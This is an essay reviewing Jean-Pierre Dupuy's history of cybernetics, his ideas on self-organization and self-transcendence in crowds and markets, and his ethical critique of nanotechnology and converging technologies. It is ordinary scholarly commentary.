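Dupuy argues that the theory of the brain influenced the computer before the computer became a model of the mind. In the usual account, engineers built the computer and psychologists then compared the mind to it. Havelange (1995), in *Article critique*, a review of the French edition, explains Dupuy's chronology, which starts with the logicians of the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed how to turn statements of logic into arithmetic, and Turing identified calculation with what a machine can do. McCulloch and Pitts then described the brain as a machine of Turing's kind. Von Neumann later set out the principle of the modern computer, which stores its instructions together with its data, and Dupuy thinks he got there by way of McCulloch's neurons. Von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer borrows McCulloch and Pitts's notation, which is good evidence for Dupuy's claim.

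From the mid-1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others developed symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them according to explicit rules. A symbolic chess program, for example, keeps a list of pieces and squares and searches through possible moves, and none of its parts need to resemble neurons. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor came to see the mind as something like a program that the brain happens to run. John McCarthy later wrote that he coined the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics.

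Dupuy finds this unfair, because symbolic AI kept the central claim of cybernetics, that thinking is computation, though it gave up the network. He most regrets the loss of interest in how collectives without a leader, such as the neurons in a brain or the buyers in a market, organize themselves. The cyberneticians had themselves been slow to see the importance of self-organization. In March 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby told them about his homeostat, a machine that rewired itself at random after a disturbance until it became stable again. Bigelow and Pitts demanded to know how such a machine could learn. Dupuy thinks this encounter began a second cybernetics, which went on to study self-organizing systems. Havelange reports that Simon dismissed it as a dead branch.

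Seager (2011), in *Review of On the Origins of Cognitive Science*, says Dupuy attributes the decline of cybernetics to arrogance and a failure to solve real problems. The cyberneticians treated psychology as "a territory to be conquered", and they missed chances to work with biologists and social scientists. Dupuy remarks that by the end of the century, family therapy was practically the only discipline still holding cybernetic meetings. The failure to solve problems was probably the more important cause, since the founders of symbolic AI were not modest either. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but their programs were already proving theorems in logic.

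### "Only a machine"

Dupuy thinks the cyberneticians wanted to show that humans are machines, not to make machines more human, as people often assume. In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published by Metanexus, he imagines a lady asking whether anyone will ever design a machine that thinks. The cybernetician replies that she is very proud of her thinking, then adds, "and yet, you are only a machine!"

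His tally of the topics at the Macy conferences supports him. He counted seventeen discussions of the logical machine as a model for both brain and computer, eleven of human and social communication, and at most five of robots.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is harder to reconcile with Dupuy's account. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow applied "purpose", a word people used about themselves, to a torpedo, which looks like humanizing a machine. Dupuy could answer that they first removed from the word everything a torpedo lacks, such as wanting to hit the ship, and then applied what was left to people too.

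Wiener, who named cybernetics, did not put people and machines on the same level. Nemenyi argues in *Robot Makes Free* that Wiener's machines are automatic but not autonomous, because somebody else has to choose their goals. In a talk at MIT in May 1950, Wiener described a future aircraft factory with two dozen robots and one human expert to "tell the machine what it has to do". Dupuy's claim therefore fits McCulloch better than it fits Wiener.

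### The quarrel with Heidegger

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger also took cybernetics to be about control, and on Dupuy's account he saw it as the height of humanism. Heidegger meant by humanism the belief that human beings are the foundation of everything, as God had been for earlier thinkers. For someone who believes this, a river has value only for its uses to people, such as generating electricity. Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for a steersman, and Heidegger saw the field as the purest case of calculating in order to govern.

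Dupuy calls this an error. He calls cybernetics an antihumanism and thinks it helped to undo humanism. An antihumanist denies that the conscious, willing self is the source of what people think and do. On this view, thoughts come from mechanisms that no individual controls, such as the structure of a language, and the self is a by-product. The term does not imply hatred of people or indifference to their suffering.

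A man might leave an unhappy marriage and enter another just like it, three times in a row. Freud explained such repetition by an unconscious wish for what hurts, which implies a second self, hidden behind the first, with its own desires. Kubie's colleagues at the Macy conferences mocked him for defending this kind of unconscious. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan later replaced Freud's wish with an "automatism of repetition", by which the man repeats his mistake as a machine repeats its cycle, and nothing in him wants to suffer. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss similarly looked for unconscious structures that operate in everyone who speaks a language or exchanges gifts.

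These French thinkers, working against a background of Heidegger's philosophy, used ideas from cybernetics to attack the sovereign self. Dupuy argues that they could hardly have done so if cybernetics had simply been the triumph of that self. His argument is better evidence of how readers could use cybernetics than of what the cyberneticians believed. Havelange reports that Dupuy thinks McCulloch understood what his work did to the self, and that Wiener did not.

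Dupuy also ends up granting half of Heidegger's case. In the Metanexus essay he concludes that cybernetics was "both things at once", and he compares the mind to a seesaw. It sinks to the level of a mechanism as an object of study, but rises almost to the level of a god as the scientist who studies that mechanism and hopes to redesign it. Dupuy asks in whose name the scientist would redesign it. He thinks her will has no foundation if it is only the product of a blind mechanism. He later found the same contradiction in plans to re-engineer nature and the human body.

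This doesn't follow as easily as he suggests. A pocket calculator is entirely mechanical, but when it gives 12 as the answer to 7 + 5, the answer is still right. A scientist's reasons could likewise be good or bad even if neurons produce them. Dupuy also holds that people can be free even if the future is fixed, so he needs a further argument to show that a mechanical brain would make their choices empty.

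### Rival histories

N. Katherine Hayles studied many of the same conference papers for *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), although she and Dupuy had apparently never heard of each other. She objected that cyberneticians came to treat information as separable from any body, as if a mind could move from a brain to a computer and remain the same. She thought this continued one part of humanism, which had also identified people with their minds and neglected their bodies. Dupuy finds her interpretation compatible with his own, but in places "even divergent".

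Pickering disputes the emphasis more directly. He thinks the cybernetic brain is an organ for acting, which adjusts to the world through feedback, and is quite different from the reasoning brain of symbolic AI. Ashby's homeostat, for example, regained its stability without representing or working out anything. If Pickering is right, cognitive science grew out of McCulloch's logic but not out of much of Wiener's and Ashby's work.

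Other historians give the conferences a smaller role. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) asks how people came to say that they live in an information age, so it treats the science of the mind as only one of several legacies of cybernetics. Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science, *Mind as Machine* (2006), covers Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace and Turing before McCulloch. Havelange accepts much of Dupuy's history but thinks he shares McCulloch's excessive faith in formal models. She points out that mathematical symbols had meanings before mathematicians removed those meanings, and doubts that anyone can explain thought by starting from meaningless symbols.

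### The branch that wasn't dead

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a network of threshold units that learned by changing the strength of its connections. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the simplest perceptrons could not compute certain functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and interest in networks fell sharply. It revived in the 1980s under the name connectionism. Dupuy considered connectionism a direct descendant of McCulloch's work, and complained that connectionists had stopped mentioning McCulloch. Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems, including those that hold conversations and write software.

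This success makes Dupuy's history look much better than it did when the French edition came out in 1994. A modern network combines an idea from each of the 1943 papers. Its units add up their inputs, as McCulloch's neurons did. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the connections to reduce the difference, much as a torpedo corrects its course. Dupuy also listed the physics of disordered systems among the fields that cyberneticians failed to engage with. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used that physics to build a network that stored and recalled memories, and in 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

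But the descent is less direct than Dupuy suggests. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net with fixed wiring could imitate one that learns, but they gave no method for training a net. The usual method today calculates how a tiny change in each connection would alter the error. With an all-or-none neuron, most tiny changes alter nothing, so engineers use units whose output varies continuously, which is closer to Gerard's picture of the brain than to McCulloch's. Piccinini's point also counts against Dupuy. If the 1943 paper's original contribution was its logic, then symbolic AI inherited that contribution, and the networks had other ancestors as well. Seager regards connectionism as new research with some links to cybernetics, sometimes strained ones, rather than as its continuation.

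Neural networks have not succeeded in quite the way Dupuy hoped. According to Havelange, Dupuy criticized the first cyberneticians for treating a network as a device that turns inputs into outputs to perform a task fixed in advance. He preferred the later view of networks as autonomous, with spontaneous behaviour worth studying for its own sake. Engineers still train networks on tasks fixed in advance, such as predicting the next word of a text. But they don't choose the individual connections, and researchers have to examine a trained network to find out how it performs its task.

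## How can a system produce an order that nobody designed?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, but a person chose that temperature. From about 1960, a second generation of cyberneticians studied systems that settle into a stable order without any such setting. Dupuy took from them the idea that a group can produce something and then follow it as if it came from outside.

### Observed and observing systems

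The thermostat belongs to first-order cybernetics, in which an observer stands outside a system and says what it is for. Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his papers, calls this the cybernetics of observed systems. Second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems, includes the observer. His example is a theory of the brain. Only a brain can write such a theory, so a complete one would have to explain how its author came to write it, which a theory of thermostats doesn't have to do.

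In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described how a system could have goals that no engineer gave it. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars, a living cell makes itself. It produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes those molecules. Maturana and Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production.

Varela, who later worked at Dupuy's research centre, used "organizational closure" for the more general case, in which a system's processes depend on one another in a loop. A system is autonomous in this sense if its own closed organization governs it. It still takes in food and energy, and outside events disturb it, but its organization determines how it responds. Sugar, for example, attracts some bacteria only because of how those bacteria work.

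### A box of magnetized cubes

In May 1959 von Foerster told a Chicago conference on self-organizing systems that such systems do not exist. Under the second law of thermodynamics, a system can become more orderly only by making its surroundings more disorderly, so nothing organizes itself alone. He kept the term for systems that draw energy and order from their environment, and argued that they can also use disorder, a principle he called "order from noise".

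Von Foerster described small, light cubes with a magnetized square glued to each face. If every face has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another, and shaking a box of them produces no order. If half the cubes have one south face, shaking joins the cubes in pairs. He measured order as *R* = 1 − *H*/*H*max, where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty about where the cubes are, and *H*max is its maximum. Pairing raises *R* from 0 to 1/log₂(*en*), where *n* is the average number of cubes per unit of space and *e* is about 2.718. With ten cubes per unit, *R* is only about 0.21, which he admitted was not impressive.

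He then changed the magnets so that the three faces meeting at one corner were north and the other three south. Shaking these cubes produced an elaborate structure that he thought fit for an exhibition of surrealist art. The shaking follows no plan, but it moves the cubes about until some happen to stick, and those tend to stay together.

Von Foerster called the magnets his "neat little trick". Whoever glued them on also determined which structures could last, so the box shows only that the whole needs no designer, since someone did design the parts. Von Foerster also compared the shaking to genetic mutation, which is a more helpful comparison because nobody designed the parts of an organism either.

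### What noise can add

The French biophysicist Henri Atlan asked what noise does to a system whose parts repeat one another. Suppose switch A is on half the time and switch B always copies it. One bit of information, a single yes or no, then describes both. If B instead copies wrongly one time in ten, anyone using A to send messages to B loses about 0.47 of each bit. But describing the two switches together now takes about 1.47 bits, because they can differ. The noise that damages the message also makes the whole system more varied, which Atlan called "complexity from noise".

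A system can benefit from random errors only if it has some repetition to spare. When an organism carries two copies of a gene, a mutation can disable one copy without killing the organism, and occasionally the altered copy does something new. If the organism had only one copy, the same mutation might be fatal. Atlan placed living things between crystal, which is too repetitive to change, and smoke, which is too varied to last.

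The extra 0.47 bits measure only what an observer doesn't know about the switches. Random misprints also make a dictionary more varied without making it better organized. Atlan's calculation can therefore show that noise has made a new function possible, but not that the system will develop one.

### Pressing the same key

If you set a pocket calculator to radians, enter 1 and keep pressing the cosine key, the display shows 0.540, 0.858, 0.654, 0.793 and so on. After a few dozen presses it settles near 0.739, which nobody typed in. Any other starting number leads to the same value, because 0.739 is a fixed point, a number that the operation leaves unchanged.

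Von Foerster's own example was to halve a number, add one, and repeat, which leads to 2 from any starting number. He called the stable result of repeating an operation an eigenvalue or, when it is a pattern of action, an "eigenbehaviour". In 1976 he proposed that the objects people perceive arise this way. When a child turns a ball in her hands, each movement changes what she sees, and what she sees guides the next movement. Once this pattern becomes stable, she perceives a ball. This may explain how she comes to recognize the ball, but it doesn't explain why there was an object there in the first place.

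Some operations never settle on one value when repeated. If you keep pressing the cosine key followed by the key for *e*ˣ, the result after each pair ends up alternating between about 2.45 and 0.46. The operation has a fixed point near 1.30, but the results move away from it. Other operations have several fixed points or none. Von Foerster noticed that "This sentence has … letters" is true with either "thirty-one" or "thirty-three" in the gap, while no number works in "This sentence is composed of … letters".

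### A crowd that follows itself

Suppose a theatre catches fire and nobody can see the exits. Each person runs where the others seem to be running, and soon the whole crowd is heading for one door. A person who stops to think is carried along. The crowd's movement consists only of individuals running, but each of them experiences it as an outside force. Dupuy calls this self-transcendence.

He used it to solve a puzzle in Sigmund Freud's theory of crowds. Freud thought that love for a leader holds a crowd together. When the leader vanishes, those ties break and everyone looks after himself, yet that is when the crowd looks most like a crowd. In *Social Self–Organization and Self–Deconstruction*, a tribute to Varela, Dupuy (2017) answers that people were drawn to the leader because others were, not because of his own qualities. He was an "endogenous fixed point", an outside point of reference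 that the crowd itself had produced. In a panic, the crowd's movement replaces him as that point of reference.

Real crowds are often calmer than this. Sociologists who have interviewed survivors of fires and bombings have found that mass panic is rare and that strangers often help one another.

Financial markets are a better example. In a bubble, you may pay €300,000 for a flat you don't want because you expect somebody to give you €330,000 for it next year, and that buyer will be thinking about the next one. Dupuy (2013), in *Crisis and the Sacred*, connects "speculation" with the Latin *speculum*, a mirror, since each buyer looks at the flat through other people's eyes. The buyers together make the price, but each of them has to treat it as a fact. John Maynard Keynes saw that a slump can work the same way. Firms that expect no customers don't hire, and people without jobs buy little,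 so the pessimism of both is justified.

Dupuy argues that a market organizes itself even in a panic, though the result may be terrible. He concludes that critics are wrong to say that markets failed to organize themselves in 2008. He also doubts that governments can calm a panic by declaring themselves outside it. When governments gave huge sums to the banks, he writes, traders decided that only panic could explain such generosity.

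A later episode counts against him. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Italy and Spain could soon borrow much more cheaply, and the bank never had to use the bond-buying programme it announced that September. So when traders panic, an authority can sometimes give the market a new fixed point, at least if they believe it has the means to keep its promise.

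### The view from inside and outside

At one of Ivan Illich's seminars in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in 1976, according to Dupuy, von Foerster conjectured that a group with rigid ties seems to its members to escape their control. *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden* (Chavalarias, 2016) quotes the conjecture at length. Von Foerster called ties between people rigid, or "trivial", to the extent that someone who already knows how the others behave learns nothing new from watching one more member. He added that an outside observer will find such a group easier to predict.

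Suppose a hundred people vote yes or no. If each tosses a coin, an observer who has seen 99 votes still can't guess the last one. If everyone copies her neighbour, the observer can work out all the other votes from a single one, but a voter may reasonably feel that nothing depends on her.

Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy (1987), in *Von-Foerster's Conjecture*, gave the idea a mathematical form and proved it. They represented individuals as probabilistic automata, machines whose behaviour depends partly on chance, and used information theory to describe the links between them. Their proof shows what follows from their definitions, so it can't show that people feel powerless for this reason. Copying doesn't always make everyone powerless, because if 99 voters copy Ann, she decides the result. The conjecture fits best when people copy one another in a circle and nobody is first.

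Von Foerster may not have originated the conjecture. Muniesa (2025), in *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information*, reports that it appears nowhere in von Foerster's published work and concludes that it is entirely Dupuy's. Muniesa illustrates it by comparing a craft workshop, which makes sense to the people in it but is hard to model, with an assembly line, which is easy to model but makes little sense to the people in it. He finds something "nastily robotic" in this way of thinking. He also thinks that online platforms have made society more like the one the theory describes.

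In *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden*, an earlier French version of his article, Chavalarias (2015) looks for evidence online. He first imagines two identical social networks with one user each. At every step, a user picked at random invites a newcomer, who joins the same network. In his simulation, one network's share of users fluctuated at first and then settled at around 80%. Every final share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so another run would have ended differently, though the network's users might have thought it was the better one.

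He then turns to an experiment that Matthew Salganik and two colleagues published in *Science* in 2006. More than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some saw how often others had downloaded each song, and some did not. The researchers divided those who saw the counts into separate groups, so that each group developed its own hits. The more strongly people influenced one another, the more they agreed within a group, but the harder it was to predict which songs would become hits. A later analysis of the same data found that, when influence was strong, the first downloads were enough to forecast the final result.

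The experiment confirms about half of the conjecture, though Chavalarias calls it the first experimental confirmation. The outside observer gained an advantage only after the first listeners had chosen. Before that, influence made his task harder. The experiment also didn't measure whether listeners felt that events were out of their control. Most probably didn't feel that way, since they were picking songs for themselves.

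### Hayek's market

Many social scientists distrust arguments that start with magnets or cells and end with societies. People, unlike magnetic cubes, can change their behavior when they learn how a system works. A listener who learns that charts are arbitrary, for example, may start looking at the bottom of the list. Varela was reluctant to apply his theory of living things to society, although Maturana and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann did so. Dupuy says he uses biology to find similar ideas that social thinkers already had, not to import it into social theory.

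His easiest case is the market as described by the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who knew the cyberneticians' work. Hayek held that a market is a spontaneous order, which people produce by their actions but do not design. Nemo explains in *La théorie hayekienne de l'ordre auto-organisé du marché* that law and prices carry the information people need to fit into an economy that none of them can see as a whole. When a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it even if they don't know why the price rose.

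Dupuy admires the consistency of this theory, and self-transcendence closely resembles it. But he disagrees with Hayek about where the blind forces of the market lead. Hayek trusted them to push people in the right direction, because he thought cultural evolution had selected good rules. Dupuy replies that a panic organizes itself by the same mechanism as a healthy market, so self-organization doesn't guarantee a good result. Hayek also thought that people ruined by the market feel no humiliation, because nobody intended to ruin them, though people who have lost jobs in a recession may disagree.

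Dale, who compares Hayek with the economic historian Karl Polanyi, makes a more political objection. He argues that Hayek associates freedom with markets and coercion with states, and so understates domination and exploitation within markets. A worker in a town with one employer deals with a person who can dismiss him, not only with an impersonal order. Markets also depend on courts and property laws, which legislators design.

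### A future that a community produces

Projected time has the same structure as a bubble, except that people coordinate on a future instead of a price. The closest economic example is Keynes's slump, in which firms treat the depression as "written in the stars" and so bring it about.

The comparison helps Dupuy with the problem that people may stop treating a future as fixed once they know why they are supposed to. A speculator who knows she is in a bubble still has to pay the market price. But she has to pay it because other people are trading at that price, whereas a predicted flood puts no such pressure on anyone until their neighbours start building defences against it.

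A warning meant to defeat itself is also more like the cosine key than a bubble, because a number that is too high leads to one that is too low. Such a process settles only if the swings shrink, and they may shrink slowly. In the mixed population described earlier, announcing a chance of disaster *p* produces a chance of 1 − 0.99*p*. A forecaster who started by announcing certain disaster, and then kept announcing whatever risk had resulted, would say 100%, 1%, 99%, 2% and so on. He would need more than two hundred announcements to come within five percentage points of the true forecast.

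A crowd or a market can reach its fixed point by trial and error, but a community threatened with nuclear war may not survive the first error. It therefore has to agree on its image of the future in advance, as Massé's planners did, a process Hayek would have called planning.

### Easier to build than to describe

In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy contrasts Norbert Wiener, who stood for control, with John von Neumann, who stood for complexity. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a network of simple neurons can do anything someone can describe exactly. In his 1949 lecture *Rigorous Theories of Control and Information*, von Neumann asked whether an exact description is always available.

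Von Neumann used the example of recognizing a triangle. A triangle is easy to define as three straight lines joined at their ends. But people also recognize triangles with curved sides, with shaded interiors, or with only the corners visible. Covering each case makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognize. Von Neumann estimated that the visual part of the brain contains about two billion switching units, and suspected that no description of what it does would be simpler than the visual brain itself. He conjectured that for simple machines the description is simpler than the machine, but that for very complicated ones "the actual object is simpler than the literary description".

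He supported this with results from logic, though he admitted to "twisting a logical theorem a little". Alan Turing had proved that no machine can predict the outcome of every other machine's calculation. This rules out a general method of prediction, but a particular complicated machine may still be predictable. Experience supports the conjecture better than the logic does. Programmers failed for decades to write rules for recognizing a cat in a photograph, and then trained neural networks that could do it.

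If von Neumann was right, engineers may have to build a sufficiently complex machine and watch it to learn what it will do. Dupuy became alarmed when he found engineers who hoped their machines would surprise them.

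## What did Dupuy find dangerous in nanotechnology and thinking machines?

Dupuy found these engineers in nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He began writing about its ethics in the early 2000s, when many of its promised machines had been designed but not built. He worried less about engineers making a mistake than about some of them counting the loss of control over a machine as a success.

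### The promise and the fear

On 3 and 4 December 2001, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held a workshop in Washington on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the workshop's report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). As Goffi (2012) explains in *Nanotechnologies, nano-luddisme, néo-luddisme*, they reasoned that living cells, computer chips and brains consist of the same kinds of matter at the nanoscale, so engineers able to work at that scale could combine them. The report sums up the division of labour in four lines. Cognitive scientists think of something, "the Nano people" build it, "the Bio people" implement it, and the IT people "monitor and control it". Dupuy called these lines a sort of haiku. He noticed that cognitive science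 came first, and concluded that the programme had inherited the contradictions he had found in cybernetics.

Eric Drexler, a former student of Marvin Minsky, made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", robots small enough to build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If every assembler copied itself once every thousand seconds, a single one would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could all multiply this way, and that small groups might be able to make them. He urged researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

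Dupuy approached the subject partly as a public adviser. He sat on the Conseil général des Mines, which advises the French government on industry, and on the ethics committee of the national institute for agricultural research. In March 2004 he contributed to a European Commission workshop in Brussels on the risks of nanotechnology.

### Surprise as success

An engineer usually decides what a machine should do and then designs a structure that will do it. In *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies* (2006), Dupuy describes a new kind of engineer who starts with a complicated structure, such as a network of artificial neurons or part of a living cell, and explores what it can do. Dupuy traces this approach to von Neumann's conjecture that a complex enough machine is easier to build than to describe. He therefore dates nanotechnology from von Neumann's 1948 lecture on automata, whereas most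 accounts begin with a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about arranging atoms one by one. The science writer Philip Ball had seen no new ethical questions in nanotechnology, and had pointed out that chemists had been rearranging atoms for two centuries. Dupuy thinks the ambition behind nanotechnology is new.

His example is the genetic algorithm. A programmer starts with many random programs, scores them on a task, and copies the best ones with small random changes. After many rounds she has a program that does the task very well, but she can't say why it works. Dupuy argues that anyone who wants to create life must want this kind of result, because living things produce novelty.

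In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and the physicist Alexei Grinbaum (2005) argue that people will in future lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. The sorcerer's apprentice, by contrast, loses control by mistake when he enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. Dupuy's best evidence that people would give up control deliberately is a remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, which he quotes in the Metanexus essay: "unless we can worry about a technology, it is not revolutionary enough."

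The argument depends on treating surprise as a loss of control, but one often occurs without the other. A programmer who can't explain an evolved program can still delete it, while someone who releases a self-copying organism may be unable to get it back even if she understands it perfectly. Surprise is dangerous mainly when a system can spread, or can do serious damage before anyone steps in.

One of Dupuy and Grinbaum's own examples illustrates the difference. In 2003 Israeli scientists made transistors from carbon nanotubes, using DNA as a scaffold. One of them spoke of getting biology "to self-assemble an electronic device". Dupuy pointed to the wording, since things that assemble themselves do not need anyone to make them do it. But the scientists used this self-organizing process to gain more control over the result, because the DNA determined where each nanotube would sit.

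The last line of the haiku is also a promise of control. Dupuy can explain this. He thinks cybernetics never reconciled Wiener's wish to control machines with von Neumann's interest in machines that organize themselves, and that nanotechnology repeated the problem. But if the programme aimed for both control and self-organization, loss of control was at most one of its goals.

### A world made of algorithms

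Dupuy thinks both the machines and the ideas behind them are dangerous. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's notion of a metaphysical research programme, a set of assumptions about the world that guide research although no experiment can test them, and holds that every scientific or technological programme has one. In his view, the converging technologies rest on the assumption that nature, life and mind are all algorithms, procedures that process information by fixed rules. Scientists first applied this model to the mind, with McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, then to life, when molecular biologists began to describe genes as a program, and only later to the laws of physics.

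Dupuy's favourite illustration comes from the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who described evolution as "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers" lurching about the earth for billions of years. Programmers invented genetic algorithms in the twentieth century, so Broderick was describing bacteria as if they were human software. He also suggested that human designers might skip evolution's wandering and "leap straight to design success". Dupuy compares this way of thinking to an act by the Swiss clown Grock, who found his stool too far from the piano and dragged the piano towards it. Dupuy thinks scientists have redescribed nature as a product of mind, though they say they are returning the mind to nature.

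Dupuy can accuse the same people of believing that everything follows fixed rules and of wanting to be surprised without contradicting himself, because a chess program follows rules at every step and can still beat the person who wrote it.

Goffi objects that the programme Dupuy attributes to nanotechnology's promoters is not officially theirs. Dupuy wrote in 2006 that the dream behind nanotechnology was to "become God". Goffi finds that ambition among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, but not in the Roco and Bainbridge report. The report calls for safeguards, for human identity and dignity to be preserved, and for people and their society to keep ultimate control. Goffi concludes that only a reader determined to be suspicious would find a plan to replace the Creator there. He still calls the report a grandiose technological utopia, and notes its prediction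 that people will invent entirely new ethical principles as the technology advances.

Dupuy argues in his defence that dreams have effects even when they are not official policy. He distinguishes technique, the devices themselves, from technology, which also includes everything people say and imagine about them. Hannah Arendt noticed that an American newspaper welcomed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 as a first step towards escape from the earth. Science fiction writers had imagined that escape long before engineers could attempt it. Dupuy therefore treats novels and popular forecasts as evidence of the aims of science.

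Space travel is a good example, because several pioneers of rocketry did read science fiction. To show that Broderick's dream mattered in the same way, Dupuy would need to identify a laboratory that chose experiments, or a government that chose projects, because of it. The Roco and Bainbridge report is some evidence of this, since public money was at stake, but Broderick's prose alone is not.

### Born instead of made

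Dupuy takes two ideas from Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). The first is that modern scientists now "act into" nature as well as observing it, starting processes that would never have existed without them. Arendt thought people had always started such processes among themselves. Someone who starts a rumour, for example, can't know where it will end. She worried that scientists could now do the same in nature, and might start processes they could not reverse.

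The second idea concerns why anyone would want to do this. Arendt wrote that scientists hoped to produce a future man who would rebel against human existence as "a free gift from nowhere" and want to exchange it for something he had made himself. Dupuy thinks the promoters of NBIC confirm this. They promise to abolish death, but he finds their discontent with birth more revealing. He thinks they resent that nobody chooses to be born or decides what abilities to be born with. He quotes Günther Anders, who wrote in 1956 that people "are ashamed to have been born instead of made". Out of this shame, people try to become their own makers, but they end up treating themselves as an out-of-date product.

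Dupuy thinks a society needs some limits, and he worries that neither religion nor nature now supplies them. Rousseau wanted citizens to treat the law as something outside them, like the weather, even though they had made it. If people came to regard the weather as their own product too, they would have no example left of anything independent of human wishes. Dupuy does not object that scientists are "playing God". He thinks that critics who use the phrase, and the scientists who mock them for it, both misread the Bible, which presents people as partners in creation.

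Arendt's contrast is too broad to work as a rule. Spectacles, vaccines and contraception all replace something given with something made, and Dupuy does not propose giving them up. He can reply that free people must set their own limits, but that doesn't help them decide where the limits should be.

### What nanoethics leaves out

Governments that paid for nanotechnology also paid for studies of its ethics. Dupuy complained in 2006 that nine tenths of the work he had read confused ethics with risk management. He thought this mistake was as serious as a physicist confusing mass with weight.

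Calculating a risk requires a harm, its probability, and a scale for measuring how bad it would be. Dupuy argues that all three are missing when a report like Roco and Bainbridge's predicts a change of civilization. Nobody can say whether such a change would be good or bad, how likely it is, or how to add up its effects on everyone. The scale is the hardest to supply, because the technology may alter the values people would use to judge it.

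He found an example in *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report by an American presidential commission on genetic engineering. The commission observed that if people could repeatedly change their characters, they might stop thinking of a person as someone who stays much the same throughout life. A man who made a promise at thirty might say at sixty that somebody else had made it. The commission did not know how people would then see such things, and it called this uncertainty. Dupuy thinks the word is wrong because there is not yet any fact to be uncertain about.

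This objection works well for a new kind of society, but it is weak for physical hazards such as a new kind of dust. If workers inhale carbon nanotubes, doctors know that lung disease is bad, and toxicologists can estimate how likely it is. Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves acknowledge that most nanotechnology in use at the time consisted of new materials, whose main problem was toxicity.

Dupuy also accused nanoethics of confusing human nature with the human condition. Opponents of enhancement may say that it violates human nature, and supporters may answer that human nature has always been changing. The human condition, in Arendt's sense, is the circumstances in which people live, such as being born, having to die, and sharing the earth with others. A drug that doubled everyone's memory would change a human ability, whereas a factory that made babies to order would change the human condition,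 even if the babies grew up with the same abilities people have now.

### An assessment that never ends

Dupuy and Grinbaum wanted to replace one-off risk studies with what they called ongoing normative assessment. They started from the fact that a published forecast can change the future it describes. Someone who forecasts technology as if it were the weather ignores this. Planners who write several scenarios allow for human decisions, but Dupuy and Grinbaum complained that these planners ignore how publishing the scenarios affects those decisions.

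The procedure has roughly five steps.

1. Through research and public debate, people form a desirable and credible image of the future, as Massé's planners did.
2. They also form an image of a catastrophe to be blocked, and keep it in the future with the small weight ε.
3. They keep only images that are fixed points, given how the public and officials will react.
4. They act, and then revise the images as events unfold. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite a theorem by Thomas Breuer, on which an observer inside a system can never have complete information about it, and conclude that no single forecast stays valid.
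5. They revise their values as well, because new facts may call for new norms.

Warnings are hard to time, because people don't believe a very early one and a very late one only describes what is already happening. Dupuy and Grinbaum also admit that an image of irreparable disaster can paralyse the people it is meant to rouse.

Dupuy and Grinbaum take their evidence on paralysis from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains ten red and ten black balls, and another contains twenty red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on a draw from the first, even though they can choose either colour and so have no reason to avoid the second. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people dislike acting without information and will do nothing, if they can, when facing an unprecedented event. The experiment supports the first claim but not the second, because Ellsberg did not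 offer anyone the option of doing nothing.

Their one example from practice is a remark by Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, who said in March 2004 that it was inevitable that a terrorist attack would get through, and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. In July 2005 four bombers killed 52 people in London. Stevens sounds much like Dupuy, but ordinary probability explains his remark, as it does the case of the town that faces a small risk of flooding every year.

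Even a writer at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped found to promote nanotechnology, praised the procedure in *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful*. She admitted that she had skipped the metaphysics and gone straight to the conclusions, which she thought closely matched what the institute already did. So people can evidently use the method without believing in projected time. Her approval also suggests that the method is too vague to restrain anyone. It has no rule for deciding who chooses the images or what would count as a reason to stop a project.

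### Possible futures and actual objects

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known objection to this kind of ethics in *If and Then* (2007). He noticed that many writers on nanotechnology suppose that something might become possible, such as a chip that reads thoughts, and then say in the same sentence that society must urgently decide what to do about it. They treat a remote possibility as a present fact without offering any evidence for it. Nordmann thought this wasteful, because people can worry about only so much, and imaginary chips draw their attention away from actual products.

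Dupuy has an answer about assemblers. He and Grinbaum wrote that self-replicating machines might never exist, and that they were examining the dream of them, which already existed. They quoted a 2004 European Commission report, drafted by Nordmann himself, according to which the idea of converging technologies would be productive even if engineers achieved only a small part of it.

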